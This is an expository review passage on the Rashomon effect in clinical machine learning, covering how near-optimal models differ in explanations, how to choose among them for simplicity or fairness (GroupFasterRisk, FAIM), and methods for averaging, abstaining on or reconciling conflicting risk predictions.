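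Other methods compare how important each variable is to each model. In *A 6 or a 9?*, Zuin and Veloso define a model's reliance on a variable as the increase in its loss when the variable's values are randomly shuffled among patients. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on that variable across the models in the Rashomon set.

The earlier example of two clinical signs shows how this works. The table gives the increase in Brier score after shuffling each sign.

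| Model | Reliance on sign A | Reliance on sign B |
|---|---|---|
| Sign A only | 0.039 | 0 |
| Sign B only | 0 | 0.039 |
| Both signs | 0.046 | 0.046 |

If the tolerance admits all three models, model class reliance runs from 0 to 0.046 for each sign. Each model relies on at least one of the two signs, but a developer who saw only these ranges might conclude that a good model needs neither.

A variable importance cloud makes this visible. Each axis shows the importance of one variable, and each dot is one model (Jin, 2025, *VAR*). Here the dots would be at (0.039, 0), (0, 0.039) and (0.046, 0.046), with none near (0, 0). Nineteen variables give 171 possible pairs of axes, so a developer would need to choose which ones to plot.

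Importance does not indicate the direction of a variable's effect. If a long clotting time raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it by the same amount in another, it may be equally important in both. The PDI would detect this conflict, and importance would show whether the variable mattered enough for the conflict to be worth discussing, so the two kinds of measure work better together.

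The result also depends on how the developer measures importance. *Which Explanation Should be Selected* (2024) addresses this by looking for agreement among several explanation methods across 200 near-optimal models.

### Typical explanations and extreme ones

Rashomon_DETECT selects models that differ most from each other, so adding more models to the pool can make the selected ones look more different even if most models agree. Suppose 49 of 50 models predict lower survival with a longer clotting time and one predicts the opposite. The algorithm may well select the exception, and a doctor who saw only three curves would not know how rare it was.

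Clustering groups models with similar explanations, so the developer can see how common each kind is. In *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 small neural networks on each of three data sets and clustered those with about average performance. One data set covered diabetes, and another contained urine tests from 147 patients with adrenal tumours and 88 healthy people. Each produced two or three clusters, few enough for experts to discuss.

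However, the clusters depended heavily on the measure of importance. Kaden and colleagues used Shapley values, on which SHAP is based, and a simpler measure calculated from the networks' weights. They compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The index was 0.26 for diabetes and 0.07 for adrenal tumours, so an expert would have seen largely different groups of models depending on the measure. Both measures gave rank correlations above 0.9 in these two data sets, so there may have been too little real variety for stable groups to form.

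In *Beyond the Single-Best Model*, Cavus, van Rijn and Biecek (2025) average the curves of all the near-optimal models instead of selecting among them. They add an interval by repeatedly resampling the models with replacement and recalculating the average. They tested the method on 35 data sets with numerical outcomes, using a tolerance of 5%. Six of the data sets had only one near-optimal model. In 15 of the other 29, the interval contained less than 70% of the best model's curve.

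Cavus and colleagues interpret low coverage as a sign that one model's explanation is unreliable. But their interval describes uncertainty about the average curve, so it narrows as the set grows, even if the individual models differ just as much. With only two models, it usually stretches from one curve to the other and so contains both. Coverage was 100% in four of the five data sets that had two near-optimal models. The method itself may therefore partly explain why coverage tended to fall as more models qualified. Plotting every model's curve, with the average on top, would show a doctor both the usual pattern and the exceptions.

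### When similar models agree

*Analyzing the Temporal Factors for Anxiety and Depression Symptoms* (2026) makes a stronger claim for agreement than Kobylińska and colleagues do. It treats consistent curves across the Rashomon set as strong evidence that an effect is a stable feature of the underlying phenomenon. This is convincing only if the models could realistically have produced different curves.

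Often only a few related algorithms fall within the tolerance. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used a generous tolerance of 15%, but its set for California house prices still contained only boosting models. For wine quality, the set contained only boosting models and forests. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) describes a search across several model classes at once, but a class still disappears from the set if the others clearly outperform it.

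The HLH set contained only forests and boosting models, both of which combine many trees. With a smaller tolerance, perhaps only the forests would have remained. The forests' curves were closer to the reference model's, so the developer might then have trusted the explanation. Kobylińska and colleagues suggest comparing their results with logistic regression, which would be a more independent check if it performed well enough.

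*Machine learning based multimodel prediction of poor wellbeing, generalized anxiety disorder* (Deshmukh, Mahajan and Wani, 2026) tested ten algorithms on 1,600 adults in Pune, India. It compared explanations for only three of them, LightGBM, XGBoost and standard gradient boosting, which are all boosting methods, so the comparison was narrow. For each of the three outcomes, the study ranked 18 predictors by SHAP importance. The rank correlations between models were high, at 0.84 to 0.95.

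The three models were not clearly tied, since the difference in AUC from LightGBM, the best model, was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. The largest gap was for poor wellbeing, where LightGBM had an AUC of 0.977 and gradient boosting 0.950. A tolerance of 0.03 would admit both, but it would also admit a random forest, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour model (which predicts from the most similar people in the data). These other models all had higher AUCs than gradient boosting but were not included in the comparison.

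Even these similar models ranked predictors differently, which the correlations obscure. Deshmukh and colleagues' tables show different top predictors for anxiety and insomnia, although they report that all three models had the same top predictor for every outcome. For anxiety, two models ranked hours of sleep first and the third ranked family history of mental illness first. For insomnia, two ranked working hours first and XGBoost ranked participation in social groups first. For poor wellbeing, working hours ranked third, fourth or ninth, depending on the model. A health programme could therefore choose different priorities depending on which model it used.

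The models may also have agreed on a pattern that exists only in this sample. Several predictors had correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 with the outcomes, compared with 0.05 to 0.20 in most earlier research. The researchers traced this to statistical patterns that recurred across the 16 neighbourhoods they surveyed. Any model accurate enough to enter the Rashomon set would learn such a pattern, so adding more algorithms would not reveal the problem, though data from other places could.

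Models built with similar algorithms can still differ. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) compared AutoGluon and H2O, two programs that train and select models automatically, on 28 data sets. H2O's near-optimal models were mostly one kind of gradient boosting, while AutoGluon's included several kinds of boosting and forests. Yet H2O's models differed more in both their predictions and which variables were important.

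Part of this difference may come from how the researchers measured importance. They used one method for all of AutoGluon's models but a different one for the neural networks from H2O, which made up 12% of H2O's sets at the smallest tolerance and 30% at a larger one. The result still shows that a developer cannot predict agreement just by counting the kinds of algorithm in a set.

### Leaving the choice to medical knowledge

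If models perform equally well, it seems reasonable to choose the one that makes the most medical sense. A model that predicts better survival with more severe bleeding, for example, would be hard to defend. *Position* (2024) also recommends choosing for medical sense, as well as for robustness or to reduce discrimination.

The HLH study shows that medical knowledge sometimes does little to help choose between models. Kobylińska and colleagues give plausible reasons for both the forest's flat platelet curve and the boosting models' sloping curves. The risk of bleeding is mostly confined to very low counts, which would explain the flat curve, and platelet counts reflect how active the disease is, which would explain the sloping ones. If doctors can explain either curve after seeing it, their knowledge does not favour one model over the other.

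Choosing a model for its explanation also makes the explanation useless as evidence. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how automated model selection makes it easy to find, even unintentionally, a model that supports a conclusion someone already holds. A pharmaceutical company, for example, could look for a model in which its drug is not linked to side effects. If HLH specialists choose a boosting model because it links long clotting times to lower survival, they cannot cite the model as independent support for that link.

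Woźnica and colleagues measure how much room a set of near-optimal models leaves for such choices. They find the variable that is among the *k* most important in the largest share of the models, then subtract that share from 1. If that variable is in the top three of 40% of the models, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 can still leave room for manipulation, although they interpret it as leaving none. Suppose age is the most important variable in every model, but the other two variables in the top three vary. The score is 0, but a company could still choose a model in which its drug appears unimportant.

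Doctors can reduce the problem by writing down what they expect before they see any curves. Clinicians stated such expectations for the prostate cancer model by Vallon and colleagues. For HLH, specialists could state in advance whether survival should keep improving at higher platelet counts and at what clotting time it should start to fall.

Researchers could then test those expectations in new patients. Suppose six-month survival is 75% with a normal clotting time and 60% with a prolonged one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 150 patients in each group, or roughly three times as many as in the whole HLH study.

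## Intensive care and emergency admissions: choosing for simplicity or fairness

When several models predict about equally well, a developer can choose among them on other grounds. The HLH researchers suggested medical plausibility. A developer could also consider how easily staff can use each model, or whether it works equally well for different groups of patients.

Black and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot justify a choice between equally accurate models. If a patient would have fared better under the model the hospital rejected, the hospital needs some other reason for its choice. Developers who compare only accuracy may also choose a model that is needlessly complex, or predicts worse for one group, when an equally accurate model would have avoided the problem.

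### Point scores for intensive care

Intensive care units use severity scores to estimate a patient's risk of dying in hospital. Staff add up points for factors such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and each total corresponds to a risk. OASIS uses 10 variables, SAPS II uses 17 and APACHE IV uses 142. Developers made many decisions about these scores by hand, such as which variables to keep and where to put the cut-offs.

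*FasterRisk* (2022) introduced an algorithm that makes these decisions automatically and produces several near-optimal scores instead of one. *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) extended it as GroupFasterRisk, which lets a developer limit the number of variables and require that the risk only rise or only fall as a variable increases.

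One of the scorecards has 15 variables. A patient with 46 points has a predicted risk of 8.6%. Metastatic cancer adds 10 points, so an otherwise identical patient with metastatic cancer has 56 points and a predicted risk of 23.5%.

GroupFasterRisk first turns every measurement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient is over 60. It then works in three steps:

1. Search for a logistic regression that predicts well within the limits on questions and variables. The search adds questions gradually and keeps several promising candidates at each stage.
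2. Remove one question from this model and try the unused questions that seem most likely to improve it. Keep each new model whose loss is within the tolerance. Do this for every question in the model, then keep the best *M* models.
3. Round each model's coefficients to whole points.

Rounding a model's coefficients directly to whole numbers can badly distort the model. Suppose three coefficients are 0.34, 0.52 and 0.95. They round to 0, 1 and 1, so the first question disappears and the other two count equally. Multiplying by 6 first gives 2.04, 3.12 and 5.70, which round to 2, 3 and 6. Dividing the total by 6 then restores almost the original model. GroupFasterRisk tries many multipliers. It rounds one coefficient at a time, up or down, to keep the loss low, so a coefficient does not always round to the nearest whole number.

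### How much choice the pool offers

The paper describes a second step in which each alternative differs from the first model by a single question. An alternative to a 40-question model, for example, would keep 39 of its questions. This may be enough for a clinician who objects to one cut-off. A clinician who wants to avoid all blood tests would have to rerun the search without them, which is feasible because producing up to ten scores of ten variables each took about 17 minutes.

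The tolerance had little effect when Zhu and colleagues demonstrated the method. They set it at 200, which by their formula admits any model whose loss is up to 201 times the best model's, so in practice the limit on the number of models determined which ones the clinician would see. The paper does not report how often the alternative scorecards give the same patient different risks.

### Comparison with the established scores

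Zhu and colleagues trained their models on MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, using 30,238 patients and 49 candidate variables. They then applied the finished scores to roughly 109,000 patients in eICU, which covers other hospitals across the United States.

| Score | Variables | AUC, MIMIC-III | AUC, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupFasterRisk | 10 | 0.813 | 0.844 |
| OASIS | 10 | 0.775 | 0.805 |
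| GroupFasterRisk | 15 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| SAPS II | 17 | 0.795 | 0.844 |
| GroupFasterRisk | 40 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| APACHE IVa | 142 | not available | 0.873 |

The eICU results are the fairer comparison because the new scores were trained on MIMIC-III patients. In eICU, the ten-variable score still matched SAPS II. Every score with results in both databases, old or new, had a higher AUC in eICU, so the eICU patients were probably easier to rank.

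The researchers could not calculate APACHE for MIMIC-III because the database lacked usable admission diagnoses. A hospital with similar gaps in its records could not use APACHE either, however well the score performs elsewhere.

The evidence on calibration is less favourable to the new scores. In the main comparison, the researchers recalibrated only their own models, using 2,000 eICU patients. APACHE IV and SAPS II predicted too many deaths, as older scores often do. When the researchers recalibrated every score in the same way, most of the difference disappeared. Among white patients, who made up 77% of the group, APACHE IV and the 40-variable score both had a Brier score of 0.064. The Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, where lower values mean better calibration, was 42 for OASIS and 114 for the ten-variable GroupFasterRisk score.

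Reducing the number of variables from 40 to ten also lowered the AUC by 0.045 in MIMIC-III and by 0.020 in eICU. If the Rashomon set included only models with an AUC within 0.01 of the 40-variable score's, the ten-variable score would be excluded in both databases. Random forests had the highest AUC in MIMIC-III but needed about a million parameters, compared with at most 82 for the GroupFasterRisk scores. Zhu and colleagues describe their scores as on par with such models, but whether they are depends on how small a difference matters to the hospital.

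Clinical researchers have since adopted the original algorithm. *Risk Factors and Prediction Models for Early and Long-Term Mortality* (2026) describes a FasterRisk score for death within 90 days of receiving a mechanical heart pump. The score uses seven predictors, the strongest being the type of device, and its predicted risks range from 3.6% to 75%.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

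*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect that simple models will often do well in medicine. Noise here means randomness in the outcome. Two patients may have identical records, yet one dies and the other survives, and no model can predict which.

An invented example shows one way noise brings models closer together in accuracy. Suppose model 1 misclassifies 10% of patients and model 2 misclassifies 15%. Chance then reverses the outcomes of a fifth of the patients, regardless of what the models predicted. Some correct predictions become errors and some errors become correct, so the error rates rise to 26% and 29%. The difference shrinks from five percentage points to three, so with a tolerance of four points, model 2 now belongs to the Rashomon set.

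Noise also makes the remaining difference harder to measure. With 200 test patients, it raises the standard error of model 1's error rate from 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points.

The argument of Semenova and colleagues starts from this extra variation and runs as follows:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample.
2. Models therefore do worse on new patients than on the patients used to train them, and the gap is larger for noisier data.
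3. Developers notice this in cross-validation and switch to a simpler family of models, such as shallower decision trees.
4. A larger fraction of the models in the simpler family is near-optimal. With so many good models to choose from, the developer may find one that is simpler still.

The fraction in the fourth step is the Rashomon ratio, the number of near-optimal models divided by the number of all models in the family. The researchers proved, under certain assumptions, that the ratio is larger for shallower trees. They measured it in 14 data sets for trees and six for linear models, and the ratio fell as the models became more complex. In a separate experiment, they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 data sets and found that, on average, this brought more trees of a fixed maximum depth within the tolerance.

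### What the argument does not guarantee

A family of models can have a high ratio but few near-optimal models. If 40 of 1,000 shallow trees are near-optimal, the ratio is 4%. If 10,000 of ten million deep trees are near-optimal, the ratio is only 0.1%, but the developer has 250 times as many near-optimal ones to choose from. The ratio can also be high when the whole family predicts badly, because a model counts as near-optimal if it performs almost as well as the best in its own family.

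*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) restates the argument with two conditions. The outcomes must be noisy enough, and the simpler models must be able to approximate the complex ones. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives an example without noise, in which a complicated rule fully determines the outcome. A simple model may then be unable to match a complex one.

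Outcomes can also look noisy just because the data lack an important predictor. In the two-sign example, a developer who recorded only sign A would see that only some patients with the sign have the event, and might attribute this to chance. Recording sign B would explain part of the difference between these patients. Noise is therefore a reason to try a simple model while still looking for better predictors.

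Most of the proofs apply to yes-or-no predictions judged by the number of errors. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully extended the results to other classification losses, and that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mainly experimental. Clinicians usually need a calibrated risk, so a developer still has to check whether the simple model's predicted risks are calibrated.

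### Listing every model

For sparse decision trees, a developer can answer the question by listing every tree within the tolerance. Semenova and colleagues did this with a program called TreeFARMS. If a hospital wants a tree that doesn't use a certain blood test, the complete list shows whether a near-optimal one exists. The answer applies only to the data at hand and to trees of the permitted size built from the developer's cut-offs.

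Searches over broader families of models are less conclusive. *CASHomon Sets* (March 2026) searches across several algorithms but yields only a random sample of the near-optimal models, because describing the exact set would take too much computation. A developer can use a simple model if the sample contains one, but a sample without one doesn't rule out that a simple near-optimal model exists.

### Choosing for fairness in the emergency department

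*FAIM* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024), short for fairness-aware interpretable modelling, searches near-optimal models for a fairer one. The models predict whether an emergency department patient will be admitted to hospital, based on age, sex, race, vital signs, the nurse's triage score and recent hospital use.

The preprint *Fairness-Aware Interpretable Modeling (FAIM) for Trustworthy Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2024) tested the method on data from Boston and Singapore. The Boston data cover 418,100 visits, 47% of which ended in admission, and the Singapore data cover 1.7 million visits, 37% of which did.

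FAIM starts with an ordinary logistic regression and builds versions without race, without sex and without both. It keeps only the versions that perform close to the original. It then draws random sets of coefficients around each remaining version and discards those that perform too poorly. Each data set yielded 800 near-optimal models.

FAIM applies a tolerance at each of two stages, and these tolerances can add up. If each is 2.5%, the final model's loss can be about 5% above the original's, which is the overall tolerance that earlier studies often used.

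The method then measures how differently each model treats groups defined by race and sex together:

- Equal opportunity is the difference between the highest and lowest sensitivity (here, the share of admissions correctly predicted) in any group.
- Equalized odds is the larger of two such differences, one in sensitivity and one in the rate of false alarms.
- Balanced error rate equality is the difference between the highest and lowest sum of the two error rates (missed admissions and false alarms).

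Lower values are fairer on all three. FAIM combines them into a fairness ranking index:

index = 1 / (*m*₁*m*₂ + *m*₂*m*₃ + *m*₃*m*₁)

Here *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ are the three measures. For the original Boston model they are 0.316, 0.316 and 0.301, which gives an index of 3.4. The first two are equal because sensitivity varied more between groups than false alarms did. When that happens, the index counts the same gap twice.

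### What clinicians can add

An interactive chart shows the 800 models ranked by the index and the variables each one leaves out. Clinicians can pick a lower-ranked model if they have a medical reason.

In Boston, nine of the ten top-ranked models left out both race and sex. In Singapore, the top model left out race but kept sex. The researchers accepted this model because leaving out sex made little difference to fairness and no one had found sex bias in Singapore's hospital admissions.

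In both cities, the final choice was the model FAIM had ranked first. The study therefore shows how clinicians could take part in choosing a model, but not whether their judgement would lead to a better one.

### The gain in fairness and its cost

The table compares the models on held-out test patients. The gap is the equal opportunity measure, in percentage points. Fair-GLM and Reductions are existing methods that build fairness into model training.

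| Model | Gap, Boston | AUC, Boston | Gap, Singapore | AUC, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logistic regression | 31.6 | 0.790 | 29.9 | 0.804 |
| Same method without race and sex | 15.9 | 0.787 | 25.2 | 0.803 |
| FAIM | 13.4 | 0.786 | 23.4 | 0.802 |
| Fair-GLM | 14.6 | 0.786 | 26.0 | 0.802 |
| Reductions | 3.7 | 0.706 | 3.5 | 0.664 |

FAIM more than halved the gap in Boston while lowering AUC by 0.004. In Singapore, it reduced the gap by about a fifth while lowering AUC by 0.002. According to *Advancing ethical AI in healthcare through interpretability*, the widespread belief that fairness must reduce performance discourages people from using such methods in clinical care. In these data, a large improvement in fairness required almost no loss of performance, though closing most of the remaining gap would have required a large loss, at least with the Reductions method.

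Most of FAIM's gain came from leaving out race and sex, which alone achieved 86% of the improvement in Boston and 72% in Singapore and does not require searching through 800 models. Liu and colleagues emphasise that FAIM improved on leaving out these variables by 7–16%, depending on the data set and measure. But in Singapore, the difference in specificity between the sexes grew from 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points.

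The gaps also depend on the decision threshold. For each model, the study chose the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. A hospital that used predicted admissions to reserve beds might prefer a different threshold, and another model might then be the fairest. The published comparison covers AUC, sensitivity and specificity but not calibration, which the hospital would also need to check in each group.

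The outcome itself is a deeper problem, because the models predict whether doctors admitted a patient, not whether the patient needed admission. In Boston, 53% of visits by white patients and 39% of visits by Black patients ended in admission. White patients may have been older or sicker, but Liu and colleagues also cite research on racial disparities in American emergency care. If doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home, a model that predicted those decisions would be scored as correct. Liu and colleagues warn that measures like theirs are unreliable when the recorded outcome is not a trustworthy standard.

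### When the fairest model is only lucky

Choosing the fairest of many models, like choosing the most accurate, risks overestimating how good the chosen model is. Suppose 800 models all have a true gap of 15 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two points. The model that looks fairest will have a measured gap of about nine points, although it is no fairer than the others. Real models share most of their errors, so the effect is smaller, but any bias from the selection still makes the chosen model look fairer than it is.

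Liu and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the model on one tenth of the data and testing it on a separate fifth. The large improvement over the original Boston model is clearly real. The extra 2.5 points over leaving out race and sex are less certain. If the admitted Asian patients were evenly divided by sex, the test set contained about 700 of each, and sensitivity in a group that size has a margin of error of about 3.4 points. Comparing models on the same patients is somewhat more precise.

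The advantage may also not hold at another hospital. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which models chosen as less discriminatory in one population could be more discriminatory in another. A hospital adopting a FAIM model would need to measure the gaps again among its own patients, and would need enough patients in the smallest group to do so reliably.

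A simple model is safer in one respect, because anyone can count its variables, but its performance is still an estimate. A 40-variable score that Zhu and colleagues trained on only the 3,505 MIMIC-III patients with sepsis had an AUC of 0.696 for sepsis patients in eICU, compared with 0.794 for the version trained on all the MIMIC-III patients.

### Many models, few real alternatives

A large Rashomon set can also offer less choice than its size suggests. Jain and colleagues studied a hospital programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs but has too few places. They counted as qualified any patient who would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. The data were a partly synthetic version of real hospital records, and the models did not use race.

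In each of 250 simulations, the programme chose among 1,000 patients. The researchers built near-optimal models in four ways and gave the places to the patients with the highest predictions. The table shows the results when 55% of patients qualified and there were places for 25%.

| Source of the models | Near-optimal models | Different selections of patients |
|---|---|---|
| FasterRisk scores with different variables | 1,386 | 734 |
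| Neural networks trained on resampled patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Neural networks with the training data reordered | 835 | 184 |
| Neural networks with deliberately altered weights | 1,000 | 26 |

The last method produced 1,000 models but only 26 different lists of patients. Two models can give every patient a slightly different risk and still rank the same patients highest.

Even the methods that produced many different lists did not remove the unfairness. Jain and colleagues divided the average number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black patients by the average among the selected white patients. A ratio above 1 means that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The lowest ratio from any of the four methods was about 1.2, but they then constructed a selection with the same number of qualified patients and a ratio of about 0.9.

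That second figure is an unrealistic target because the researchers constructed the selection using each patient's illnesses in the following year, which no hospital knows when it allocates places. The floor of 1.2 is more informative because it suggests that choosing among models trained on the same records may not correct a bias in those records. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients never got a place under any model.

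Jain and colleagues suggest collecting better information about the patients whom models overlook. They also tested a partial lottery that needs only one model. Three-quarters of the places go to the patients with the highest predictions, and the rest are drawn at random from the next-highest patients, a group twice as large as the number of places left. With places for 25% of patients, 95.2% of those selected were qualified, about the same as with the near-optimal models. With places for half of the patients, 88.5% were qualified, compared with about 90% without the lottery.

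## Giving clinicians several models: averaging, abstaining and reconciling

A developer who can't settle on one model can keep several. The hospital's software can then show the clinician the average predicted risk, the range from the lowest risk to the highest, or a prediction only when the models agree. It can also show every prediction and let the clinician pick.

The two-sign example shows how these options differ. Model A uses only sign A, model B uses only sign B, and clinicians treat patients whose risk exceeds 25%.

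| Group (50 patients each) | Observed risk | Average | Range | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 4% | 12% | 12–12% | Both models: don't treat |
| A only | 20% | 26% | 12–40% | Models conflict |
| B only | 20% | 26% | 12–40% | Models conflict |
| Both signs | 60% | 40% | 40–40% | Both models: treat |

### Averaging the risks

Averaging improves the Brier score from 0.173 to 0.163. With squared error, an average can never do worse than its members typically do:

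Brier score of the average = mean Brier score of the models − mean variance of their predictions

The variance measures how far apart the models' predictions are for the same patient. Here it is 0.14² for the half of patients on whom the models conflict and zero for the rest, which averages to 0.0098. The model that uses both signs still does better, with a score of 0.150.

Averaging offers no such guarantee for decisions. The averaged model predicts a 26% risk for each of the 100 patients with one sign, just above the threshold, although their observed risk is 20%. Clinicians would treat 150 patients instead of 100, and net benefit would fall from 0.10 to 0.083. At this threshold, a hospital would do better with either single-sign model than with their average.

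The average ranks patients as well as the two-sign model does, with an AUC of 0.77, but its predicted risks are too close together. Recalibrating it with the two-number formula that de Jong and colleagues recommend for new hospitals would change its predictions to about 3%, 22% and 58%. The patients with one sign would then fall below the threshold, and net benefit would rise to 0.117, matching the two-sign model's. Developers therefore have to validate an average as they would any new model, and recalibrate it if necessary.

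### Showing a range or abstaining

For patients with one sign, the observed risk falls within the models' range of 12–40%. For patients with both signs, the models all give the same prediction, but it is 20 percentage points too low. A clinician who took a narrow range to mean certainty would therefore be most confident about the patients whose predictions had the largest error.

Predicting only when the models agree on the decision covers half of the 200 patients. The other 100 have an observed risk of 20%, so not treating them is better at a 25% threshold. But a clinician who is told only that the models conflict doesn't know that risk. The ensembles of image networks that answered only when unanimous also left the harder cases to clinicians.

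*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* proposes a more detailed rule for when to abstain. The rule measures consistency by combining the ensemble's margin (how clearly the combined prediction favours one answer) with how much each model's prediction varies when the input changes slightly, and it sends cases with low consistency to an expert. In tests with language models, ensembles let substantially fewer wrong predictions through unchecked than a single model did, but sent moderately more cases for review.

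The paper assumes that the expert is always right, which is unrealistic in medicine. It also sets the cut-off at 50%, so a hospital that scans patients whose risk of thrombosis is above 2% would have to measure the margin from 2% instead.

### Using the conflict to correct the models

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that two people who accept the same data can't go on defending models that substantially disagree. Their method, reconciliation, works as follows:

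1. Find the patients to whom the first model gives a risk more than δ above the second model's, and those for whom the reverse is true.
2. Compare each model's average prediction in such a group with the group's observed event rate.
3. Shift the predictions of a model that is clearly wrong so that their average matches the observed rate.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than δ for fewer than a chosen share of patients, α.

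If two models' average predictions for a group differ by 28 percentage points, at least one must be 14 or more points from the observed rate. Removing an average error of *e* for a share *s* of all patients lowers the Brier score by *s* × *e*².

Suppose δ is 10 points. For patients with only sign A, model A has the larger error, so its prediction changes from 40% to the observed 20%. This lowers its Brier score by 0.25 × 0.2², from 0.173 to 0.163. Model B is corrected in the same way for patients with only sign B. The models are then within eight points of each other for every patient, so the procedure stops. Both now recommend treatment only for patients with both signs, which gives a net benefit of 0.117.

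Patients with both signs still get a prediction of 40% instead of 60%, because the models never disagreed about them. Roth and colleagues stress that their method guarantees that the models will agree, but not that their predictions will be correct.

The result implies that two equally accurate models with large conflicts can always be improved. This seems to contradict the Rashomon effect, but Roth and colleagues explain that the effect arises when developers restrict themselves to one family of models. The corrected model A no longer belongs to the family of single-sign models because its prediction now also depends on sign B.

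Reconciliation needs enough patients in the groups where models conflict. With 10 events among 50 patients, the 95% interval for the event rate is about 11–33%, which rules out model A's prediction of 40% but not model B's 12%. In a study as small as the one on HLH, a conflicting group might contain ten patients, two of whom died. Their true risk could be from about 5% to 50%, so the data could rarely show which model was wrong.

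The number of corrections is limited:

corrections ≤ 16 × (sum of the two Brier scores) / (α × δ²)

For models A and B, with α at 5% and δ at 10 points, the limit is about 11,000 corrections, but two were enough. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) were the first to implement the method, in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*. They tested it on five non-medical data sets, covering crime, income, credit and census records. Within each pair of models, the predictions quickly became almost identical.

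Behzad and colleagues also combined larger sets of models by reconciling them one after another. Poor models can make an average less accurate, but sequential reconciliation produces an accurate model as long as one model in the set was accurate. The final model is also accurate for a minority group if one model predicts well for that group and the group is large enough. The size requirement matters in hospitals because the groups that models serve badly often have few patients in the data.

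Even reconciled models can lead to different treatments. Risks of 24% and 26% count as agreement if δ is 10 points, but they fall on opposite sides of a 25% treatment threshold. Behzad and colleagues describe an extension by Du and colleagues (2024) that also makes the models agree on the best action.

### Three ways to reduce disagreement

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, adapted reconciliation and added two other methods.

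In outlier correction, the developer finds people whose recorded outcome contradicts a strong consensus among the models, reverses that outcome in the training data, and retrains the models. This makes sense if the record is wrong. But if 1,000 patients each have a true risk of 5%, about 50 will have the event, and all 50 may look like outliers. Reversing their outcomes would train the models to predict no risk for such patients.

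Local patching finds the people in a separate validation set who are most similar to a new patient. If a model's errors for these neighbours are mostly in one direction, the method shifts the model's prediction for the new patient, provided the shift doesn't worsen the Brier score among the neighbours.

The researchers used only five neighbours, which they think is probably too few. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 20% risk for a patient and for five similar people. About a third of the time, none of the five will have the event. All five errors are then overestimates, and the patch lowers the patient's predicted risk to zero.

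Pairwise reconciliation starts with the two models that differ most. It takes the larger group in which one model's predictions are consistently higher and corrects whichever model has the worse Brier score there:

shift = λ × (observed rate − model's average) + (1 − λ) × (consensus − model's average)

The consensus is the average prediction of all the models, and λ sets how much weight the observed outcomes get. For patients with only sign A, a λ of 0.5 would lower model A's prediction from 40% to 23%, halfway between the observed 20% and the consensus of 26%. The method keeps a correction only if it improves the Brier score in that group by at least a set amount.

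The tests covered income, reoffending, moving house and travel time to work, so there is no medical evidence for any of the three methods. For each data set, the researchers kept the 25 models with the best Brier scores. Disagreement is the share of people for whom two models' predictions differ by more than five percentage points, averaged over all pairs of models. The table shows relative changes compared with simply averaging the 25 models.

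| Method | Change in disagreement | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Local patching | −19% to −40% | −4.2% to −0.5% |
| Pairwise reconciliation | −90.5% to −99.8% | −0.7% to +2.6% |
| Outlier correction and reconciliation | −57% to −67% | +0.3% to +2.4% |
| Reconciliation and patching | −89% to −99% | −2.3% to −0.1% |
| All three | −88% to −99% | −0.7% to +2.4% |
| Best single model | None | −0.1% to +2.6% |

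The fall in disagreement is weak evidence that predictions improved, because pairwise reconciliation pulls models towards the average by design. Replacing every model's prediction with the average would remove all disagreement without making any prediction better. The best single model was more accurate than pairwise reconciliation in three of the four data sets.

Haghighat and colleagues recommend combining reconciliation with patching, mainly because patching brings predictions closer to the outcomes of similar people. They measure this by the average absolute difference, which rewards overconfidence. For people with a true risk of 20%, the difference is 0.32 if a model predicts 20% and only 0.20 if it predicts zero. In all four data sets, simple majority voting, which also pushes predictions towards 0 or 1, did better on this measure than patching, and adding patching to reconciliation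 lowered accuracy. A hospital trying these methods would have more reason to start with pairwise reconciliation and check its calibration in new patients.

### Voting among models with different explanations

Rashomon_DETECT selects a few contrasting models for a doctor to examine. Zuin and Veloso developed the Rashomon Ensemble, which instead combines contrasting models by vote. In their main experiments, they trained 100,000 decision trees on random subsets of the variables and kept those that performed about as well as a reference model, or better. They grouped these trees by SHAP values, chose one representative from each group, refined it by adding variables, and combined the representatives.

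On three public medical data sets, the ensemble did about as well as the best standard method. Its AUC for heart disease was 0.839, compared with 0.834 for CatBoost, but the data covered only 303 patients. For hospital readmission of patients with diabetes, the AUCs were 0.618 and 0.619, and for breast masses the ensemble's AUC was 0.001 below the best method's.

The ensemble looked better when the test patients came from a different hospital or department. Zuin and Veloso trained models to predict Covid-19 deaths on 453 patients from one Brazilian hospital and tested them on 4,018 from another. The ensemble's vote did better than any single model in it. It also did better at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, with models trained on 154 examinations from a geriatrics department and tested on 166 from a neurology department.

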